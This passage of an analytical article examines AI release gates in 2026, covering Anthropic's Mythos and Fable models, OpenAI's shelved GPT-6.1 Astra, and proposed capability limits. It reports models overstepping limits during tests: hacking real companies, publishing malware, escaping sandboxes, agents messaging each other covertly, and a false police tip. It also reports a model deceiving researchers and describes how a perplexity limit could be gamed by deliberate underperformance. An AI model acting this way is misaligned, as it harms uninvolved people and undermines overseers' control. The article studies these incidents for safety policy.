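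Anthropic calculated its scores from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Its best models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, based on a line fitted to eight models. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was about 1.0 point above it. That is less than a month's progress and within the margin of error.

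The same jump can also look like eight months of progress in two:

| Question | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead of the old trend was Mythos Preview? | 5.8 ÷ 13.6 years | About 5 months |
| How much progress came after Opus 4.6, if that model was on the line? | 2 months expected + 5 extra | About 7 months' worth in 2 |
| How much, at the steepest pace Anthropic calculated? | 4.3 × 2 months | About 8.6 months' worth in 2 |

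Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and the last two answers include the progress Anthropic would have expected in that time anyway. For the third answer, Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, then compared the slopes. The recent slope was 4.3 times as steep if the second line began at Opus 4.6, but only 1.86 times as steep if it began earlier. The 4.3 figure is fragile because its second line joins only two models. The five-month figure is more reliable, though it also depends on Mythos Preview's score. That score has wide error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

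Anthropic attributes the jump to advances by its human researchers but says it can't publish the details. The return to trend with Opus 4.7 doesn't show whether such jumps will recur, since Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview. But even one jump of this size means a company needs the safeguards for its next model five months early.

### A test without enough hard tasks

METR used a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

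To find the horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people attempting them know less about the background than an employee would. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace a professional for two working days.

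METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When it added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so 16 hours is best read as a minimum. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If there are few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are in the set. Even for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.5, the uncertainty was wide: METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

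Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. In one of them, Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges on every attempt. A company can't use such a test to show that a model is safely below a threshold, so it has to rely more on judgement until somebody writes harder challenges.

### A public version after nine weeks

In April, Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Its 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no company had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class,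 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly.

Anthropic had therefore published the condition in advance, but without a standard by which others could judge whether the company had met it. None of these announcements specifies, for example, how long the safeguards would have to withstand expert attackers. The two statements in June are also hard to reconcile. By Anthropic's later account, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and outsiders spent weeks attacking them, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June. Perhaps the company only meant that it had not finished, but anyone relying on that statement would have expected a longer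 wait.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to the Glasswing partners on the same day with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 differs mainly in its classifiers, which send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. They do the same when someone seems to be extracting Fable 5's answers on a large scale to train a rival model. Anthropic expected this to affect less than 5% of sessions and knew that it would redirect some harmless requests. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

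The evidence for opening access was fairly strong. Anthropic reports that outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of trying. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway, arguing that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely and that it could make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

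### The government steps in

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It could do this because it had kept the weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict frontier models.

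The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company then tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

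Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government should block releases only through a clear and transparent legal process. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic had not published a clear standard for opening access either. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks only after the suspension. The draft scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same.

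### Did defenders use the time?

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were still at an early stage when Fable 5 came out. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and that they had patched 75. It noted that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. It also said that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

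The number of flaws of all severities rose over the following months. The May figures are the ones Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Flaws reported | Projects affected | Flaws known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) |

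Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own software without announcing it. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, though verified flaws have not necessarily been repaired.

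The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, only 217 of them marked as fixed. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had reported only a fraction of the findings to anyone who could fix them. But 217 is also well below the 629 fixes on Anthropic's own dashboard. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) had already complained in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that Anthropic's figures did not match one another.

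Garrity also found that Claude overrated the flaws' severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers did so for 51.3%. By November, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities credited 442 flaws to Anthropic, and VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may not have thought most of them worth exploiting.

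Restricted access gave developers time to make repairs, most clearly at large companies with their own security teams. In the nine weeks before Fable 5, open-source projects could fix only a small share of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic used the same weeks to build its classifiers, which had to protect the software that was still unpatched after 9 June.

### Who chose the defenders?

Anthropic decided whom to protect first. When it expanded the programme in June, it looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people with few partners, because a repair to Firefox or Linux also reaches users who have no connection to Glasswing.

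Anthropic acknowledged that the first group given access included too few organisations from power, water and healthcare, and it added some in June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Who Controls the Glasswing Coordination Chain* objects that most security teams had no way to join the coalition that controlled access and disclosure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all among the first partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Much of the world runs on their software, so including them made sense, but their business ties to Anthropic are a reason to want someone else to choose the partners.

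After the export controls, Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use Mythos 5. Some American organisations regained access on 26 June, when the government approved it, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. In April the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large cybersecurity projects. Six months later, security teams were still applying to Anthropic, which had expanded its programme to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

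## OpenAI in late 2026: a shelved model and a proposal for agreed limits

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small, selected group. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months later OpenAI's leaders proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become.

### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. The model could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

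The Wall Street Journal broke the story. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and went beyond the tasks they had assigned.

The last fault is closely related to the model's appeal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A persistent model keeps looking for another way when something blocks it. Customers want this when the obstacle is a bug, but the model should stop when it lacks permission. Persistence can therefore help a model pass a readiness gate but cause it to fail a safety gate.

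Most of the safety gates in Anthropic's policy concern what a model could do for a malicious user, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of what it tended to do on its own.

It isn't clear who at OpenAI made the decision, although the company's leaders have the final say under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome to the press. OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but attempts to deceive researchers sound more serious. Still, a test result stopped a release, which never happened with GPT-2.

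OpenAI may have lost less than it seems by shelving the model. It had released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, only that month, and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It was also short of computing power. Demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. And the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety. OpenAI's safety reasons may still have been sincere, but we can't tell from this case what it would do if a competitor were ahead and the failed model were its only way to respond.

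### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, perhaps a month after it had planned to release a new Astra. Little is publicly known about what OpenAI changed in the meantime. In September, the Associated Press called the decision a delay, while The Wall Street Journal called it a cancellation. "Delay" is more accurate if GPT-6.2 is the same model with further training.

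If OpenAI corrected the model by training it on situations like those it had failed, the model might have learned to respect its permissions, or only to behave well in situations that resemble the test. OpenAI would need new tests, not used in the training, to find out which and decide how far to trust the result. By contrast, the engineers who repaired the Long March 5 could identify the part that had broken.

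The best public guide to OpenAI's rules at the time is its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, though it covers how the company handles frontier models in general. OpenAI says there that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The document divides a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | OpenAI's main approach |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in a sandbox |
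| Internal deployment | Test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely |
| External deployment | Protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, the company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

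Thirty-five seconds is fast for a human organisation but a fairly long time for a computer program. A model that writes 100 words a second would produce another 3,500 words in that time, and many copies may be running at once. The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the order. If detecting a problem takes an hour, that delay matters far more than the 35 seconds that follow.

OpenAI had begun to tighten its rules before it tested GPT-6.1. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution, which was that one of its models had escaped a test environment.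 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also started to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, and its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

These measures may do more for safety than the shelving did, because a pause in training can keep a developer from building a dangerous model, while a decision about release comes after the model exists.

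### A shelved model still exists

A shelved AI model can still do harm, unlike Chang'e 7 while it waits for its next launch window. The developer's staff may use the model to write code or run experiments, and thieves may try to steal its weights. It has fewer users than a public model, but they may give it access to the company's own software, including the systems that train its successor. If it tends to exceed its permissions, it could therefore do serious damage even with no customers using it. The developer also has a strong reason to keep using such a model, since it may program better than anyone on staff.

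For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes a mandatory gate before "broader internal deployment", which leaves room for limited use before the test. Some early use is unavoidable, because the testers have to run the model. It is not publicly known whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed this evaluation, or whether staff kept using it after September. It could have met the standard for internal use but not for public release.

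On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

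The employees' opinions come from one outlet's reporting, and "many" could mean a small fraction of either company, but some of these people presumably had direct experience of the models. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, but did not address the risk from models it has already built. Anthropic did address that risk, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. However, it did not promise to do so, and it had given up its general commitment to pause nine months earlier.

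Keeping the best models internal would also make AI development harder for outsiders to follow. Outside researchers found weaknesses in GPT-2 and Fable 5 because they could use them. If developers never release their strongest models, outsiders will know only what the developers choose to tell them, and only the developers will benefit from the models.

### Limits for every developer

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a rule about how capable a model may be, which would apply whether or not the developer released it. They argue that keeping people in control of the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

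*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass a capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI wants the same rules to apply to every developer, so that the cautious ones don't lose ground to the rest. By its own account, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models that September, it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic cited the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause, and a limit that every developer kept would solve that problem.

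The proposal resembles the Chang'e programme's plan of orbiting, landing and returning, since both divide progress into steps and put the preparation for each step before it. But the lunar planners defined their steps by tasks. Anyone can tell whether a probe has landed, and an orbiter will not land softly by accident. The steps in OpenAI's proposal are levels of capability. A developer could pass one during training and find out only afterwards, so it would have to measure the model often and stop some way short of the limit.

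The two plans also have different purposes. The Chang'e phases are goals the planners want to reach as soon as they are ready, while OpenAI's thresholds are upper limits that a developer could in principle stay under permanently. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

Judged by the four parts of a gate, the proposal is less complete than the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra:

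| Part of the gate | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI's own alignment standard | Enough safeguards for the next level, with no first level set |
| Evidence | OpenAI's internal tests | A demonstration of the safeguards |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI | Not specified |
| Consequence of a "no" | No release | Not specified |

These gaps are forgivable in a first proposal, which other developers would want to negotiate, but some will be hard to fill. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI tools, each new model could raise the limit for the next one. Somebody would also have to inspect models that their developers regard as trade secrets.

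OpenAI had been moving in this direction for some time. In his September article, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for common measurements, and in November the company suggested one.

### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits a week before Altman and Brockman did, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also published OpenAI's own scores. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) says the limits could be based partly on perplexity, so other measures could also be used.

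Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model the beginning of a passage and records the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, then moves on one word and repeats this to the end. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) If the passage has *N* words to predict, and the model gave them probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

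perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A lower score is better. Suppose two models see "The probe" and have to predict the rest of "The probe landed on the Moon".

| Next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| landed | 6.25% | 25% |
| on | 50% | 80% |
| the | 50% | 62.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 50% |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

On average, Model A's uncertainty at each step is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and Model B's to a choice between two. A perfect predictor would score 1, but no model can reach that on fresh text because writing is never fully predictable.

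OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The description is plausible because understanding a text helps a model predict what comes next, whether that is the next line of a proof or the last page of a detective story. Measuring perplexity also takes little computing power and no human graders. It can keep distinguishing between better and better models, unlike one of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview solved every hacking challenge. And perplexity usually falls smoothly as developers add computing power, so a developer can estimate a large model's score before training it. This is a great advantage when developers need to avoid crossing a limit by accident.

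Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped establish that regularity as lead author of a well-known 2020 paper. He is also the proposal's most prominent critic on this point.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan gave Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

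The first and third objections are connected. Developers first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. This can make the model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without improving its text predictions, and sometimes it makes them worse. Tools and extra time to reason also help a model in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by other means, most obviously reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because a model rewarded for completing tasks can learn to cheat at them or to ignore restrictions that get in its way.

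Gaming the test might take little effort. In the example above, a developer could take Model B's predictions, halve every probability, and spread the other half evenly over 100,000 possible words. Each correct word would then get about half its earlier probability, and Model B's perplexity would rise from 2 to about 4, making it look no better than Model A. But it would still rank the possible words in the same order, so the developer could quickly undo the change and recover the stronger model. An inspector with full access to the model could catch this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one, such as training the model to do badly on the sort of text used in the test.

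Ordinary benchmarks have a similar weakness, since a model can deliberately fail them. But companies have had a commercial reason to score as well as possible, and a capability limit would give them a reason to score badly.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, and a company may prefer a measure on which its own models have room to grow. But the objections don't depend on his motives, and Anthropic published its scores anyway. His objections are strongest against using perplexity alone. A limit that also included performance on long tasks would be harder to get around, although it would bring back the problem of finding tests that are difficult enough.

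### Is there a better yardstick?

A better measure than perplexity may not solve the problem. The writer Gregory Lewis has argued that AI capability has no good scale.

The difficulty is clearest with distances between scores. Suppose a third model, C, has a perplexity of 1.5. In perplexity, the gap between A and B (4 to 2) is four times the gap between B and C (2 to 1.5). But researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the first gap only about 2.4 times the second. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't determine from the models which scale gives the true distances. With a lander's speed, by contrast, a drop from 40 to 20 metres per second is twice the drop from 20 to 10, and it is still twice as large if engineers convert the speeds to miles per hour.

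Comparing perplexity to IQ doesn't help, because IQ has the same defect. An IQ of 130 means that a person scored higher than about 98% of the population, not that they are 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

OpenAI's proposal is about how far AI should exceed people, so it needs a scale that can place both and measure the distance between them. Perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction, places people oddly low. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI became superhuman years before it could do most office work.

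A single gate separates models above a line from those below it, so the models have to be in the right order, but the distances between them don't matter. Developers could set the line at a model they know they can monitor and agree not to go beyond it until they have better safeguards. They could then choose the next line from experience with the models just below it. But they can't space out a series of limits in advance and assume that equal steps on the scale carry equal risk. Kaplan's objections are more damaging, because a model with a worse perplexity score may be more capable, and then even the order is wrong.

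### Would an agreement be legal?

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the public support of the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers agreed to delay better engines, their customers would have a good case, and a shared limit on AI capability looks similar in principle. But to win, the subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself.

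The November proposal is riskier in this respect because it asks the companies to make an agreement. Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could answer that they were limiting a hazard, not protecting their prices, but they would be arguing this in court with a great deal of money at stake.

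Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about much of that work, because companies that share a method for testing models or warn one another about a security flaw do not restrict what anyone can sell. A common limit on capability, which OpenAI now wants, is much closer to what the law forbids.

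In November, for *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have good reason to be wary of an exemption, which the largest developers could use to keep out smaller ones or to avoid competing in ways unrelated to safety. But guidance would give the companies limited protection, because it only tells them what regulators intend to do, and the September lawsuit came from customers.

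The companies could avoid most of the antitrust problem by asking the government to set the limit. Competitors may legally lobby together for a regulation, and a company that obeys one isn't conspiring. In the article, Lehane asks Congress for mandatory rules based on capability. Until Congress passes them, each developer can lawfully hold back its own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it bears the cost alone.

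## AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

Safety gates depend on tests like the ones that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Such tests can do harm if a model attacks real companies instead of imaginary ones. In 2026, models from four developers got into real companies' systems while being tested.

### Four attacks from a test with an open door

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that neither company knew about the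 connection. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case.

| Claude model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
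| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

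Mythos 5's software was available for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The damage could have been worse if the software had stayed available longer or reached ordinary programmers, who would have had less protection.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By the next day it had found three cases in which AI tests had reached real systems, the earliest from April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

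Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model, so it may have released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 without having read the evidence of their attacks in its own files. If so, its release decisions couldn't have taken that evidence into account.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) This was a reasonable first reading, since Anthropic had ordered the models to attack something and misinformed them about where they were. By September it had changed its mind, and it regretted relying on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it ought to stop, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

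Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded at only about 1% of its steps that the systems were real.

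Researchers also replayed parts of the run with small changes:

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, as before |
| A plain statement that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet | Never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
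| A reminder to stay within the task, immediately before its next step | Stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

Mythos 5 was about as likely to continue when it had acknowledged that the target might be real as when it had not. A clear order usually stopped it, but the effect wore off within a few steps.

The case against the other models is weaker. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. The internal research model stopped by itself, but in most replays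 from that point it carried on.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it regrets one training decision. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. Its pre-release tests were not sensitive enough to show that the difference mattered.

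### OpenAI's models break out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

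The agents were meant to work separately, but they had begun leaving messages for one another in an internal service for installing software, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. These actions did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they expected the test to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

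A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a July outage caused by the agents did not understand what had been happening. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were online again. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. OpenAI then isolated the main model's weights and delayed some training.

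That model was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so no release gate could have prevented the incident.

### Meta, Google and a test with the internet on

Meta's incident resembled Anthropic's. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular let Meta's Muse Spark model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's system. Developers get less protection from using outside testers if they all use the same ones. Meta promised a full account after its investigation (Fortune, 2026). Google also confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that there were three.

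Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. This was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer tests in this way.

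### A false tip to the police

All these models had been given hacking tasks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, some of it during more ordinary work. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required payment or an access code, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal.

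In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already released to the public, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy things, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

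The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Closing the connection

Anthropic had already paused some training over the summer and moved teams to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job. Anthropic also introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online.

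In October, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This puts a gate on testing itself, with access staying off until a stated condition is met, although Anthropic will decide when its monitoring is reliable enough.

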